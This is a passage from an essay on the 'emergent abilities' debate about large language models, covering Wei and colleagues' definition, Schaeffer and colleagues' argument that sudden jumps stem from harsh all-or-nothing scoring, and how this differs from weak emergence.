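The word "emergence" is confusing because it is also used in a different argument about prediction. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Its examples are tasks such as three-digit addition, on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did well.

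Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden jumps often come from how researchers score the models. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Accuracy per digit can therefore improve steadily while the score for whole answers jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many jumps disappeared when they used a smoother score, and they produced new jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsher one.

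This explains many of the jumps without removing the forecasting problem. A customer needs the whole answer to be right, so to them the jump is real. A smooth score helps forecasters only if they know in advance how it translates into the ability that matters. This problem largely remains. More computing power reliably improves models, but Nguyen (2026) describes such regularities as holding only in closely related settings. They also don't cover every property. Over the two years of releases that Rabanser and colleagues studied, accuracy rose much faster than consistency.

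Whichever side is right about the jumps, the debate is about predicting larger models from smaller ones, while weak emergence is about how a system's behavior follows from its parts. Wei's definition could apply to an ability that anyone with the large model could find in a minute by testing it, or even to one that follows from its weights by a short calculation. Conversely, a model could behave in ways that nobody can derive without running it, even if every smaller model behaved the same way.
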